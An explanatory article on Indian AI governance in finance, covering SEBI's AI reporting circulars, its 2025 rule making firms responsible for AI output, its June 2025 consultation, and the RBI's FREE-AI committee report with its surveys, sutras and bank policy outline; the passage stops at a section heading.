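# MediaNama's reporting on AI rules from India's financial regulators, RBI and SEBI

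## MediaNama and how Indian financial regulators make AI rules

MediaNama is an Indian online publication on the business and regulation of technology. Nikhil Pahwa, a journalist and digital rights campaigner, founded it in June 2008. Its topics include artificial intelligence and payments, which India's financial regulators partly oversee. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, regulates banks, non-bank lenders and payment firms. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates exchanges, brokers, mutual funds and investment advisers.

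India has no general law on AI, so banks and brokers look to documents from their own regulators. These documents differ widely in legal force. They include SEBI's June 2025 consultation on AI in securities markets, the August 2025 report of the RBI's FREE-AI committee, and the RBI's December 2026 guidance on model risk (the chance of loss or harm because a model is wrong or a firm uses it wrongly).

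### A publication that takes part in what it reports

Before MediaNama, Pahwa edited ContentSutra, the Indian sister blog of paidContent. In *Are you a Western news company looking to expand to India?*, an interview for Harvard's Nieman Lab, he told Welsh (2015) that he had wanted to cover everything digital, not just digital content. Publishing Next lists him as founder, editor and publisher. His CV (Pahwa, 2025) lists profit and loss, hiring and finding new revenue among his duties. He therefore runs both the newsroom and the business, though his titles don't show who holds the shares.

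Pahwa has spoken more about his approach to money than about figures. He told Welsh that MediaNama had always aimed for profit rather than scale, while most online publications he saw in India were losing money. He also described a hard advertising market, in which publishers typically waited 150 days after a campaign for payment and Google took about 85 percent of online advertising. Three years later, in Newslaundry's *TMR Chutki Nikhil Pahwa on how he balances activism and journalism* (2018), he argued for keeping media funding clean at a time when advertisers were influencing editorial decisions. These remarks are old and don't show how much of MediaNama's present income comes from advertising, events or readers.

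Publishing Next describes MediaNama's readers as decision makers in the digital industry, policy specialists, entrepreneurs and investors, who follow payments among other fields. The details of a draft rule can matter commercially to these readers. Pahwa told Welsh that MediaNama obtains documents, reports on data and takes part in government consultations. He called it "fairly opinionated" and said it aims for an open, fair and competitive digital economy. MediaNama also holds events, which Pahwa says have reached more than 15,000 people.

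Pahwa is also a campaigner. He led SaveTheInternet.in, the 2015 campaign for net neutrality (the principle that network operators should treat all internet traffic alike), and co-founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group he chaired until 2018. He writes on his website that he has given evidence to Parliament's IT committee and joined consultations held by ministries and the telecom regulator. He told Newslaundry that activism and journalism are two sides of the same coin. MediaNama is therefore likely to have a point of view, and its editor has sometimes taken part in the kind of process it covers.

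### MediaNama on general AI policy

This account of MediaNama's AI coverage draws on five articles. One is MediaNama's (2021) write-up of a discussion it convened on data policy and AI. Two are news reports: Pandey's *MeitY Recommends AI Governance Board, Ethics Committee and Audits* (2025) and Parasnis's *Is India's Copyright Act Ready for AI-Related Challenges?* (2025). The other two are explainers: Azdhan's *What MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines Say About Liability, Regulation & Responsible Innovation* (2025) and Bansal's *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law* (2026). MeitY is India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. All five deal with general AI policy, and none is about an RBI or SEBI document.

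According to the write-up of the 2021 discussion, self-regulation by the AI industry might not be enough, because of the gap between the people who develop the technology and the people it affects, though it could be explored for low-risk uses. Vidushi Marda, then of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, wanted regulation to start earlier. She said that "you can sow the seeds for harm at the design stage", or during development or deployment, and that regulators need not wait for a finished application. A financial regulator would find that advice hard to follow, because it usually encounters an AI system only when a bank or a broker puts it to use.

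The November 2025 explainer covered the IT ministry's *AI Governance Guidelines*. Azdhan used the ministry's own terms to introduce them, as a framework to balance innovation with accountability. The law firm Khaitan & Co, in *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), traces the guidelines to a sub-committee that a government advisory group set up in 2023. The ministry published the sub-committee's draft in early 2025, received more than 2,500 submissions, and that July appointed a new drafting committee from government, academia and industry. The committee concluded that existing laws could deal with a substantial portion of the risks from AI.

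That conclusion left much to existing regulators. The final text, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), contains recommendations under six headings, an action plan with short, medium and long-term steps, and practical guidance for industry and regulators. The government's summary, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists the new national bodies the committee recommended: an AI Governance Group, an expert committee on technology and policy, and an AI Safety Institute.

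Two months later the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises the government on science, went further in the same direction. Bansal explained that its white paper set out a "techno-legal" framework in place of a standalone AI law. Under this framework, much of the governing is done by technical controls built into the AI system, which operate from design to retirement and are backed by existing laws. A lender's system might, for instance, record every loan decision and hold back any decision without a logged reason. The lending rules would stay the same, and the software would help enforce them. Bansal's headline correctly gave the official position in January 2026, but by July the IT ministry's senior official was saying something different.

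### Why finance got AI proposals of its own

India's sector regulators moved first on AI, without a general AI law in place. In *SEBI's Consultation Paper and the winds of AI Governance*, Avasarala and Kunhambu (2025) attribute the regulators' stronger push to the lack of a comprehensive statute and the government's reported preference for light regulation.

This is the interpretation of two outside lawyers, and the regulators' own reasons were narrower. Firms in the securities market were already using AI tools in their operations and in serving clients. In a December 2024 board paper, SEBI staff argued that SEBI should make these firms responsible for the tools to protect investors, and that doing so would also lead the firms to take deployment more seriously. According to Khaitan & Co's *FREE AI Framework* (2025), the RBI set up its committee the same month to identify the risks of AI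 adoption in finance and recommend a regulatory framework. Neither regulator needed a new AI law to begin, because each already licensed and inspected the firms and had statutory powers to instruct them.

The Independent Directors Databank (2025) reports that stock exchanges, brokers and mutual funds widely use AI and machine learning for market surveillance, social media analysis, order execution, customer identity checks and customer support. The possible harms differ by use. A poor support chatbot annoys a client, whereas a faulty order-execution system can lose the client's money in seconds, and a surveillance system that misses manipulation harms investors who never dealt with the firm. A regulator that knows the market can tell these cases apart more easily than the drafters of a law for every industry.

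National policy then adopted ideas first tried in finance. According to a legal note on the Creative First website, the IT ministry's guidelines took their seven guiding principles, or "sutras", from the RBI committee's report, published three months earlier. The telecom regulator has since followed the same sector-by-sector approach. It released draft guidelines on responsible AI on 30 October 2026, and Rai (2026) discusses them in *TRAI & AI*.

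The weakness of this approach is that the RBI has no general authority over a technology company that sells a bad model to a bank, though it can discipline the bank for relying on it. The bank can pass some duties on to the company by contract if it has the bargaining power, but a small lender buying from a large AI company may have very little. A general law could place duties on the developer directly.

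### The general law: promised, then delayed

Official opinion moved towards such a law during 2026. In February the government was still using existing legislation, amending the rules under the Information Technology Act to define AI-generated content and to require online platforms to take it down within three hours once a court or competent authority had flagged it. By April, according to Aryan (2026) in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, a newly formed government body, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to argue for a single legal framework covering AI companies, including the developers of large language models and chatbots. Financial regulators have trouble reaching these firms.

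In early July, the IT Secretary, S. Krishnan, said that the ministry had so far relied on the IT rules and other existing provisions, but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). He would not give a date. Later that month Ojha (2026), in *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!*, a Hindi report for Business Standard, described some of what the government was considering. The law might set a broad risk framework for any company launching a new AI service in India. Officials were also reviewing the liability of AI firms and "safe harbour", which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

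On 8 October, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that a consultation paper on AI regulation would appear within a month and would be the foundation of India's techno-legal framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, listed the paper's themes as safety, a human-first approach, skills, inclusion and the restriction of harm. On 23 October, the minister said that the risks of AI now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported this alongside the government's statement, only months earlier, that India did not need a cross-sector law at that stage.

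The consultation paper did not appear that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to recent advances in AI models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. India has said it intends to legislate, but a general law would still need a consultation, a bill and a vote in Parliament before it could bind anyone. Banks and brokers will therefore take their AI rules mainly from the RBI and SEBI for some time yet.

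### What each kind of document can do to a firm

News about AI rules often groups together documents with different legal effects. A firm can ignore some without legal consequences but can be fined for ignoring others. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Document | Who writes it | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Committee report | Members whom the regulator appoints, often from outside it | None |
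| Consultation paper | The regulator, usually through its staff | None |
| Draft guidance | The regulator, usually through its staff | None while it remains a draft |
| Final guidance | The regulator | Depends on the wording and the legal power behind it |
| Circular (the RBI also issues "directions") | The regulator, under powers in a statute | Yes, where it gives a binding instruction |
| Amended regulation | SEBI's board, by notice in the official gazette | Yes |

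A committee report is advice to the body that asked for it. RBI's *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement (FREE) of Artificial Intelligence(AI)* (2024), the press release that set up the FREE-AI committee, names Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a professor of computer science, first in its list of members. The RBI later announced that it was placing the committee's finished report on its website, but publishing the report did not turn its recommendations into rules. The IT ministry's guidelines have much the same standing. Matthan (2025), a member of the committee that drafted them, wrote in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* that the document contains recommendations and that the government must decide which of them to carry out.

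A consultation paper comes from the regulator itself, so it is a better guide to what may follow, but it is not binding. On the cover of a June 2026 paper about advertising, SEBI (2026) warned that its proposals "are tentative and do not represent the final regulatory position". SEBI published the June 2025 paper, *Guidelines for Responsible Usage of AI/ML in Indian Securities Markets*, to solicit comments, so the "guidelines" in the title are ones it may issue later. Draft guidance is usually closer to a finished text, since the regulator has already chosen its wording, but a firm that disregards it breaks no rule.

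Final guidance is the hardest type of document to classify. If the regulator cites a statutory power and writes that firms "shall" do something, the document may be binding whatever its title. If it writes that firms "should" or "may" do something, they normally face no penalty for departing from it. A bank would still be unwise to ignore such guidance, because RBI supervisors inspect banks and can ask why one didn't follow it. General rules also still apply, so a lender can be fined if its AI system leads it to break the rules on outsourcing or the treatment of borrowers.

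The position is much clearer for circulars and directions. The Banking Regulation Act of 1949 lets the RBI give directions to banks and fine those that disobey, and separate statutes give it similar powers over non-bank lenders and payment firms. Under the SEBI Act of 1992, SEBI can fine a firm for breaching its regulations or directions, and can suspend or cancel the firm's registration. Some AI obligations already have this force, such as the AI reporting requirements that SEBI had prescribed earlier and refers to in its June 2025 paper.

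An amended regulation requires the most formal procedure and is the hardest to undo. SEBI has already amended its regulations once to address AI. It published a consultation paper in November 2024 on making firms responsible for the AI tools they use, and SEBI staff put the proposal to the board in December. The amended regulations followed early in 2025, months before SEBI opened its broader consultation that June.

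## SEBI's proposed rules for AI in securities markets

When SEBI opened its consultation in June 2025, binding rules already required firms in the securities market to report the AI systems they used. Since that February, firms had also been responsible for what those systems produced. The consultation was mostly about the steps a firm should take before anything goes wrong.

### The reporting duty of 2019

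SEBI issued three circulars on AI in 2019. The first, in early January, covered brokers and depository participants (the firms through which investors hold shares electronically). The second, later that month, covered exchanges, depositories and clearing corporations, and the third, in May, covered mutual funds.

SEBI's circular *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems* (2019) requires brokers to submit a form within 15 days of the end of each quarter. The exchanges and depositories combine the forms into a report for SEBI. The circular's broad definition of AI includes neural networks, decision trees, chatbots and some statistical methods. A broker must state what each system does, whether it places orders or gives advice, whether an outside provider built it, and what the firm has claimed about it. The form also has a free-text box for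 describing safeguards against abnormal behaviour. SEBI described most AI systems as "black boxes" and did not want firms to misrepresent the financial benefits of products built on them.

The main purpose was to build an inventory. In *AI Roulette*, senior advocate Nakul Dewan wrote that the mutual funds' version left unclear what SEBI would do if a firm's disclosure dissatisfied it, and set no threshold for how good the logic behind a system's advice must be. His criticism applies to the brokers' version too. The exchanges' combined form does have columns for adverse audit remarks and for irregularities found at inspection, which give SEBI a starting point. But a broker with poor safeguards could meet its reporting duty by describing them accurately.

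The inventory did show SEBI where AI was being used. By December 2024, according to SEBI's *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*, exchanges and similar institutions were using generative AI to review documents. Some of the systems firms reported dealt directly with investors, which SEBI's staff gave as a reason to go beyond reporting.

### Responsibility for output since 2025

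SEBI published its proposal on 13 November 2024. It accepted comments only until 28 November, as TaxGuru (2024) noted. The board approved the amendments on 18 December, according to Informist's *SEBI OKs amending rules on use of 3rd party AI tools* (2024), and the main ones took effect on 10 February 2025.

The new regulation 16C, in SEBI's *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* (2025), covers anyone SEBI regulates who uses AI tools, whether that person designed them or bought them, and "irrespective of the scale and scenario of adoption". SCC Online (2025) lists what the user is solely responsible for:

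- the privacy, security and integrity of investors' data
- the output of the tools it relies on
- compliance with the law.

The law firm Fox Mandal notes that a matching amendment applied to exchanges and clearing corporations from the same day, while the depositories' version took effect on a different date.

The main objection was to the word "solely". Business Standard's *FPI lobby opposes Sebi's proposed norms for regulating AI and ML* reported that the Asia Securities Industry & Financial Markets Association, a lobby group for foreign investors, argued that a one-size-fits-all approach could lead to over-regulation and asked for shared responsibility instead. The objection has some merit, because a broker often can't inspect the model it rents. But if the broker and the software company shared responsibility, each could send an injured client to the other. SEBI kept "solely" and made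 no exception for small uses. Its reasons are not public, because SEBI removed the comments and its analysis of them from the published board paper, citing confidentiality.

A broker can probably still recover its losses from a vendor under their contract. In its June 2025 paper, SEBI proposed that firms agree with vendors in advance on "rights and remedies for poor performance".

### The working group and its models

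The June 2025 paper began with a working group that SEBI asked to study practice in India and abroad and prepare guidelines. Exchanges, brokers and mutual funds told the group how they used AI. The group also studied the 2021 principles of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, and guidance issued the same year by IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators. SEBI published the paper on 20 June, after its technology committee had considered the group's report, and took comments until 11 July. In the month or so after the paper appeared, Sandeep Parekh, a securities lawyer, called it one of the first measures on AI by an Indian regulator (Parekh 2025).

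Much of the draft closely follows IOSCO's six measures, including a named senior manager, testing away from live systems, clear contracts with vendors and disclosure to clients. SEBI went further by asking firms to send it regular accuracy results and audit findings, and to keep a model's input and output data for at least five years.

### What firms would have to do

The section on model governance is the longest of the five. A firm would need an internal team able to oversee its models throughout their life, and a senior manager with enough technical knowledge to be responsible for them. It would have to document how it built and checked each model, track versions, and be able to replay past events to find out what went wrong. It would also need a fallback for when a system fails. People who had no part in building a system would audit it, and SEBI would receive their findings.

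SEBI wrote that firms "shall share accuracy results of AI/ML models with SEBI on periodic basis", but did not specify how often or how accuracy should be measured. Accuracy is fairly easy to measure for a tool that reads identity documents, but much harder for a chatbot, whose answer may be correct in general and wrong for the person who asked. Firms would also have to make models "sensitive to diverse cultural backgrounds and values", and SEBI did not explain in the paper how a supervisor would check that.

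The disclosure duties would apply where AI may directly affect clients, for example in algorithmic trading, portfolio management, and advisory and support services. Firms would have to tell clients the product's purpose, risks, limits, accuracy and any fees, as well as the quality of the data behind it, in language they can understand. Complaints would go through SEBI's existing grievance system.

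Firms would first test a model in an environment separate from the live one, under both calm and stressed market conditions. They would then run a "shadow" test, in which the model receives real traffic. In such tests, the model's answers normally don't affect clients. Firms would keep monitoring the model after launch because it can change as it takes in new data.

SEBI also wanted firms to document each model's logic, so that its outcomes are "explainable, traceable and repeatable". This standard is hard to meet with generative AI, because a language model may give different answers to the same question, and SEBI described such models as generally difficult to explain in an annex to the same paper. A firm could make the outcomes traceable by storing every question and answer, but it would still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

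Under the proposed rules, a model should not favour one group of clients over another, and firms should look for biases in their data, remove them and train staff to recognise them. But financial firms routinely sort clients into groups. Mutual funds had told SEBI that they used AI for customer segmentation, and a cautious retired investor ought to see different products from a young one with a high income. The paper contains no test for telling such differences in treatment from discrimination.

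The proposals on data privacy and cybersecurity add the least to existing requirements. Firms would need a clear policy on both. They would also have to handle personal data as existing law requires and report technical glitches and breaches to SEBI and other authorities under existing rules.

SEBI's proposed rules mostly use "shall" for independent audits and reports to the regulator, and "should" for testing and fairness. If the final text keeps that pattern and SEBI makes it binding, a firm might be more likely to face a penalty for skipping an audit than for testing a model badly.

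### The lighter tier

SEBI proposed a "regulatory lite framework" for AI that does not directly affect clients, such as tools for internal compliance, market surveillance and cybersecurity. For these tools, firms would still need a skilled internal team and periodic reviews with accuracy reports, and would have to follow all the testing and data security provisions. They would not have to meet the requirements on disclosure, fairness, independent audits and fallback plans, or make a senior manager responsible.

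Some of SEBI's choices for the lighter tier are odd. A cybersecurity tool would still be subject to the provision on cultural sensitivity but not the one on having a backup when the tool fails. The lighter tier also includes a point 5.1(n), but the list ends at (m), so one of the intended duties is unknown.

A larger problem is that the proposal divides systems by whether they directly affect clients, not by how much harm they could do. Market surveillance would get the lighter rules, while a chatbot that answers clients' questions about fees would get the full set. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, asked SEBI for a risk-based approach with proportionate audits focused on high-risk uses (DSCI (2025)). The two tiers partly meet this request, but a risk-based scheme would probably put surveillance in the stricter tier.

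The 2025 amendments apply at any scale and in any scenario, so a firm would still be responsible for an internal tool's output under the lighter tier, where SEBI asks for fewer precautions.

### Risks to the whole market

In an annex, SEBI listed six risks with possible controls for each. Firms "may refer" to these controls, so they are weaker than the five heads, and SEBI or the exchanges would carry out several of them. In the table, a circuit breaker is an automatic halt or limit on trading, and a kill switch turns off a misbehaving system.

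| Risk | How the harm arises | Controls SEBI suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake accounts, news or videos move prices | Digital signatures on AI content; reports of suspicious activity; investor education |
| Dependence on few providers | One provider's failure disrupts many firms | Firms report their AI vendors and use several; closer monitoring of dominant vendors |
| Herding and collusion | Firms with similar models and data act alike | Varied models and data; exchanges watch for herding; audits for collusion; circuit breakers |
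| Unexplainable output | Nobody can judge whether a model suits its use | Detailed records; interpretable models or explanation tools; human review of outputs |
| Model failure | A flaw spreads across markets | Stress tests; circuit breakers and kill switches; human oversight |
| Lack of accountability | A firm breaks rules, or blames the AI for losses | Trials in a controlled "sandbox"; human accountability; staff training |

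Herding shows why tests at individual firms are not enough. Suppose twenty brokers use models trained on the same price history, and each model sells when a share falls by 5 percent. The first sales push the price lower, which sets off more sales. Each model may have passed its own firm's tests, since selling after a fall is reasonable for one broker. Only someone who can see all the orders can spot the pattern, which is presumably why SEBI suggested that the exchanges look for it.

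SEBI needs the same wide view of firms' dependence on a few providers, and a list of vendors is a simple first control. The 2019 form has boxes for the name of an AI tool and whether an outside provider was involved, but not for the provider's name. A list would let SEBI see how many brokers would be in trouble if one large AI company's service went down. Telling firms to use several suppliers is harder, because it costs money and because two suppliers may run their products on the same underlying model.

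### When a broker's chatbot gives wrong advice

Suppose a client asks her broker's chatbot where to put savings she will need in six months. The chatbot, which the broker bought from a software company, recommends a fund of small companies' shares without mentioning the risk. The fund falls by a quarter, and she complains.

Under the 2019 circular, the broker should already have reported the chatbot, including that it gives investment advice. The 2025 amendments make the broker responsible for the chatbot's output, including the mistake, regardless of who built the chatbot or how many clients used it. The broker is also responsible if the advice broke SEBI's other rules.

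The amendments do not settle how much care the broker should have taken, or what the client will get back. Being responsible to SEBI for an output does not mean the broker owes the client a fixed sum, and she would still have to pursue her complaint and show what the chatbot told her. Business Today asked in the November 2026 headline of *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) who pays when an algorithm gives investors the wrong advice, so the question was evidently still open nearly two years after the amendments.

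SEBI's June 2025 proposal would help a customer with a complaint about a broker's chatbot mainly by preserving evidence. The broker would have to store the chatbot's inputs and outputs for at least five years and keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct events in order. It would also have to tell customers beforehand that the service uses AI and how accurate and limited the AI is. SEBI could ask for the test results and the name of the senior manager responsible, and the broker's contract should state what it can recover from the software company. The paper does not set a formula for compensation, and it has no equivalent of the "tolerant supervisory stance" that the RBI's committee later proposed for a firm's first AI error.

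It is also unclear whether the proposal would have stopped the advice from reaching her. The working group recommended a human in the loop (a person who reviews or approves an AI system's important decisions) throughout a model's life. But the five heads do not generally require a person to check an answer before a client sees it, and the annex lists human review of outputs only as a possible control. Requiring such a check would also make a chatbot much less useful. A more practical rule might let the chatbot answer questions about fees or account forms by itself but require it to pass requests for a recommendation to a qualified employee.

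### Objections to the 2025 paper

The Data Security Council also asked for clear definitions of "AI/ML models" and "AI/ML systems", with a glossary. SEBI had used "model" interchangeably with application, algorithm, tool and technique, and had defined AI partly as methods for making computers "mimic human decisions to solve problems". The definitions matter to a broker whose chatbot combines a language model, a database of funds and fixed rules. If the "model" is the whole product, the broker must test and audit all of it, and might have to do so again after changing the database. If the "model" is only the language model, the audit could miss an error in the fund data.

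Dewan wanted the final guidelines to cover four points: human oversight of consequential decisions, explanation standards, emergency stops that firms test periodically, and responsibility for AI regardless of who built it. The 2025 amendments already cover the last point. The request for explanation standards is more useful, because the paper calls for explainable outcomes but doesn't specify how much explanation is enough. Dewan did not expect anyone to argue for a complete ban, and pointed out that SEBI itself uses AI to scan social media for investment fraud and check mutual fund advertisements for misleading claims.

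### SEBI's statements in 2026

SEBI will have to answer these objections in the final text. So far, the only guides to its position are speeches by its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey. In August 2026 he repeated that firms remain responsible for the AI tools they use, according to IANS's *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026). In September he said that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could change how India's securities markets operate. He said the hardest job for regulators would be ensuring that technology on such a scale does not weaken accountability (Amar Ujala's *तुहिन कांत पांडे* (2026), in Hindi).

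SEBI's *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* separately warned firms about a newer danger, AI tools that find software weaknesses quickly and on a large scale. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example. The June 2025 paper had treated cybersecurity mainly as protecting a firm's own AI systems and data, but outsiders can use AI to attack a broker that uses none.

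By 24 October SEBI was finalising the guidelines. IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026) reported that the chairman described a tiered framework with accountability standards, data controls, kill switches and human oversight, in line with IOSCO's recommendations. SEBI was also exploring a sandbox where firms could test new AI tools under controlled conditions. The 2025 paper had only suggested kill switches and sandboxes in its annex, so SEBI seems to have become more serious about them.

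On 15 November SEBI's chairman said that detailed guidelines would come soon. They would include mandatory disclosures and a human in the loop for critical decisions, according to IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026). How widely the human-in-the-loop requirement applies will depend on which decisions SEBI counts as critical. A large automated trade surely qualifies, but a chatbot's recommendation to one client may not.

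On 21 November 2026, seventeen months after the consultation paper, Business Today described SEBI as still preparing the guidelines. The 2024 proposal had become law in under three months, but it only assigned responsibility, while these guidelines must set out how very different firms should build, test and monitor their systems.

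## The RBI committee's FREE-AI report

SEBI wrote its 2025 proposals mainly to limit the harm AI could do. The committee the RBI set up in December 2024 also wanted more financial firms to use AI. The RBI released the committee's report on the "Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI" (FREE-AI) on 13 August 2025. Half of the report's 26 recommendations are about encouraging adoption.

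### The committee and its task

The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) lists eight members. Pushpak Bhattacharyya of IIT Bombay chaired the committee. The other members were:

- Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, a former president of the technology industry body NASSCOM
- Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the school of data science and AI at IIT Madras
- Abhishek Singh, a senior official in the IT ministry
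- Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal
- Anjani Rathor, chief digital experience officer of HDFC Bank
- Sree Hari Nagaralu, head of security AI research at Microsoft India
- Suvendu Pati of the RBI's fintech department.

The committee had members from a large bank and an AI supplier, but none from a consumer organisation. Its list of 19 meetings with stakeholders doesn't include a consumer group either.

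The committee had to assess how far financial firms in India and abroad had adopted AI, review how other regulators supervised it, and recommend a framework for managing its risks. After hearing from firms, the committee decided to put particular emphasis on innovation.

### What the surveys found

The RBI ran two surveys in the first half of 2025. Its supervision department sent a short questionnaire to 612 banks, non-bank lenders and other supervised firms, which together held close to 90 percent of the sector's assets. The fintech department surveyed 76 firms in more depth, including some fintechs and technology companies, and then interviewed technology or digital chiefs at 55 of them. The committee gave no response rate for either survey. It reported that 68 firms in the smaller survey, or 85 percent of respondents, wanted a regulatory framework, but 68 is 89 percent of 76.

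Of the 612 firms, 127 (20.8 percent) were using or developing at least one AI system. The figure is low largely because of small urban co-operative banks. According to Indian Cooperative's *RBI Panel flags AI gap in Co-op Banks, moots shared ‘Landing Zones’*, the survey covered 264 of them and only 16 used AI. Without these banks, the share rises to about 32 percent.

Earlier RBI surveys had given a very different impression. In 2023 and 2024, more than three-quarters of banks had AI chatbots, an RBI deputy governor said in Business Standard's *Benefits of AI should not overshadow prudent risk management*. Both results can be right, because the 2025 survey included many firms that are not banks and counted every firm equally, from a tiny co-operative to the State Bank of India. It therefore didn't measure how much of India's banking depended on AI.

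The RBI also asked about safeguards. Of the 127 firms with AI, 28 percent kept a human in the loop, 21 percent monitored their models for drift (a loss of accuracy as customers or conditions change), 18 percent kept audit logs and 14 percent ran regular audits. About a third tested for bias, but only during development. The firms reported these figures themselves, so the true figures may be lower.

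The firms had 583 AI applications in use or under development. Customer support accounted for 15.6 percent of them and credit underwriting (deciding who gets a loan) for 13.7 percent. The committee described these common uses as typically lower in risk, but later in the report it gave credit underwriting as an example of a high-risk use. Few firms were auditing their systems.

Two-thirds of the firms in the smaller survey were exploring generative AI, mostly through limited experiments such as internal chatbots. They hesitated to use it in financial services for customers because of sensitive data, bias and answers that can't be explained. All these figures are from early 2025 and probably understate the use of AI today.

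### Seven sutras and six pillars

The committee set out seven principles, which it called sutras, after the Sanskrit word for thread:

- **Trust is the foundation:** AI should strengthen public trust in the financial system.
- **People first:** people have the final authority and can override AI.
- **Innovation over restraint:** other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
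- **Fairness and equity:** AI should not discriminate, and should help more people use financial services.
- **Accountability:** the firm that deploys an AI system is responsible for its decisions, as SEBI's rules already required in the securities market.
- **Understandable by design:** firms should understand the outcomes of their AI systems and make disclosures about them.
- **Safety, resilience and sustainability:** systems should be secure, withstand failures and use energy sparingly.

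The third sutra is the most contentious, though it is little more than a tie-breaker because it applies only when other things are equal, which they rarely are. For example, a new lending model might reach people whom banks have always refused, but its developers might not yet know whether it treats women fairly. A bank could cite innovation to justify launching the model or fairness to justify waiting, because the committee described the sutras as an interconnected whole and did not rank them.

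The recommendations fall under six pillars. The first three in the table promote innovation and the last three deal with risk, with 13 recommendations in each group. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses.

| Pillar | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Provide data and computing power | Shared data platform; AI sandbox; Indian-built models |
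| Policy | Adapt rules to AI | Consolidated RBI guidance; graded liability; standing committee on AI |
| Capacity | Build skills | Training for boards, staff and supervisors |
| Governance | Control AI inside each firm | Board-approved AI policy; AI checks before product launches |
| Protection | Prevent and limit harm | Complaint channels; red teaming; incident reporting |
| Assurance | Check that systems work as intended | AI inventories; audits; public disclosure |

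### Shared data, Indian models and a sandbox

Large banks have far more repayment records on which to train models than small lenders do, so the committee proposed a public data platform that would collect and standardise data from across the sector. The platform could connect to AIKosh, the government's existing library of datasets. Anonymisation and similar techniques would protect personal data, and regulators, industry and academics would jointly govern the platform. The committee did not explain why a large bank would share data that gives it an advantage over its rivals.

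Smaller firms could also rent computing power through shared "landing zones". The committee suggested that the RBI set aside ₹5,000 crore (50 billion rupees) for shared infrastructure and innovation, and consider another ₹1,000 crore a year for five years. Reuters' *India cenbank committee recommends AI framework for finance sector* (2025) highlighted the infrastructure and the fund on the day the report came out. Experts told Computer Weekly that gaps in data infrastructure and talent could slow adoption. Firms in the RBI's surveys had named the same two barriers, along with cost, computing power and legal uncertainty.

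The committee also wanted AI models built in India for Indian finance. It argued that a model trained on Indian regulations, laws and financial products should give more precise answers than a general-purpose language model, and would reduce dependence on foreign infrastructure. An RBI subsidiary or an industry body could build a base model for others to adapt, for instance to offer banking by voice in every Indian language. The committee assumed these models were needed and discussed only how to develop and maintain them. It did not compare them with a general model that can look up the RBI's rules, which would probably be much cheaper.

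Shared data and models could also lead to herding, a danger the committee described elsewhere in its report. If two hundred small lenders adapt one base model, a flaw in it could lead all of them to refuse the same kind of borrower, who would have nowhere else to borrow.

The AI sandbox would give firms computing power, models and data to build and test systems before launch, but would not exempt them from any rules. In the RBI's existing regulatory sandbox, firms can try products on real users and have some rules relaxed. The new sandbox would be most useful to small firms that can't afford their own test environment, though they would learn little from it about how customers respond to a product. The committee thought the RBI could open it within a year.

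### What a bank would write down

Each bank's board would approve an AI policy, as boards already do for credit, cybersecurity and outsourcing. The policy would sort uses of AI by risk. Summarising documents might be low risk, a customer chatbot medium risk, and deciding on loans or moving customers' money high risk. Grading uses by possible harm is better than SEBI's two tiers.

An annex outlines such a policy in eight parts. For a lending model, a bank would write down what the model is for, who is accountable for it and how complaints about it reach someone who can act. It would also describe how it tests the model and checks for bias, where the data comes from and what the vendor is liable for. Before launch, it would consider whether a refused applicant has adequate recourse and knows she is dealing with AI. The board would review the policy at least once a year. A bank could easily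 fill in the outline with generalities, so the outline's effect would depend largely on how closely supervisors read the policies.

The bank would also keep an inventory of its AI systems, updated every six months, listing each system's purpose, risk level, outside suppliers and any complaints about it. A cluster of complaints from one district might be the first sign of a biased model. Regulators would keep an anonymised register for the whole sector, which could help them spot herding.

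When something went wrong, the bank would fill in an incident report. The Reserve Bank of India published a one-page sample form with the committee's report. If a lending model started refusing nearly everyone from one district, for example, the bank would record when this began and when staff noticed, tick the box for credit decisions, and name the model and any vendor. It would describe what the model should have done, what it did instead, the suspected cause and the immediate response, such as switching the model off. It would also rate the impact as low, moderate or high.

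The form has no field for the number of customers affected, the compensation due to them or earlier incidents of the same kind. The omission of earlier incidents matters most, because a supervisor who wants to be lenient about first errors needs to know whether the same kind of error has happened before.

Auditors would check the data, the model and its decisions. The internal audit of a document summariser could be brief, while independent experts would audit high-risk or complex systems. The committee wanted auditors to certify that the data is unbiased, which they can't do for a lending model. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. Auditors can test for particular biases but can't rule out all of them.

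Firms would publish information about their AI systems, safeguards and complaints in their annual reports and on their websites. They would also tell customers when they are dealing with AI and let them switch to a person.

### The case for tolerating a first error

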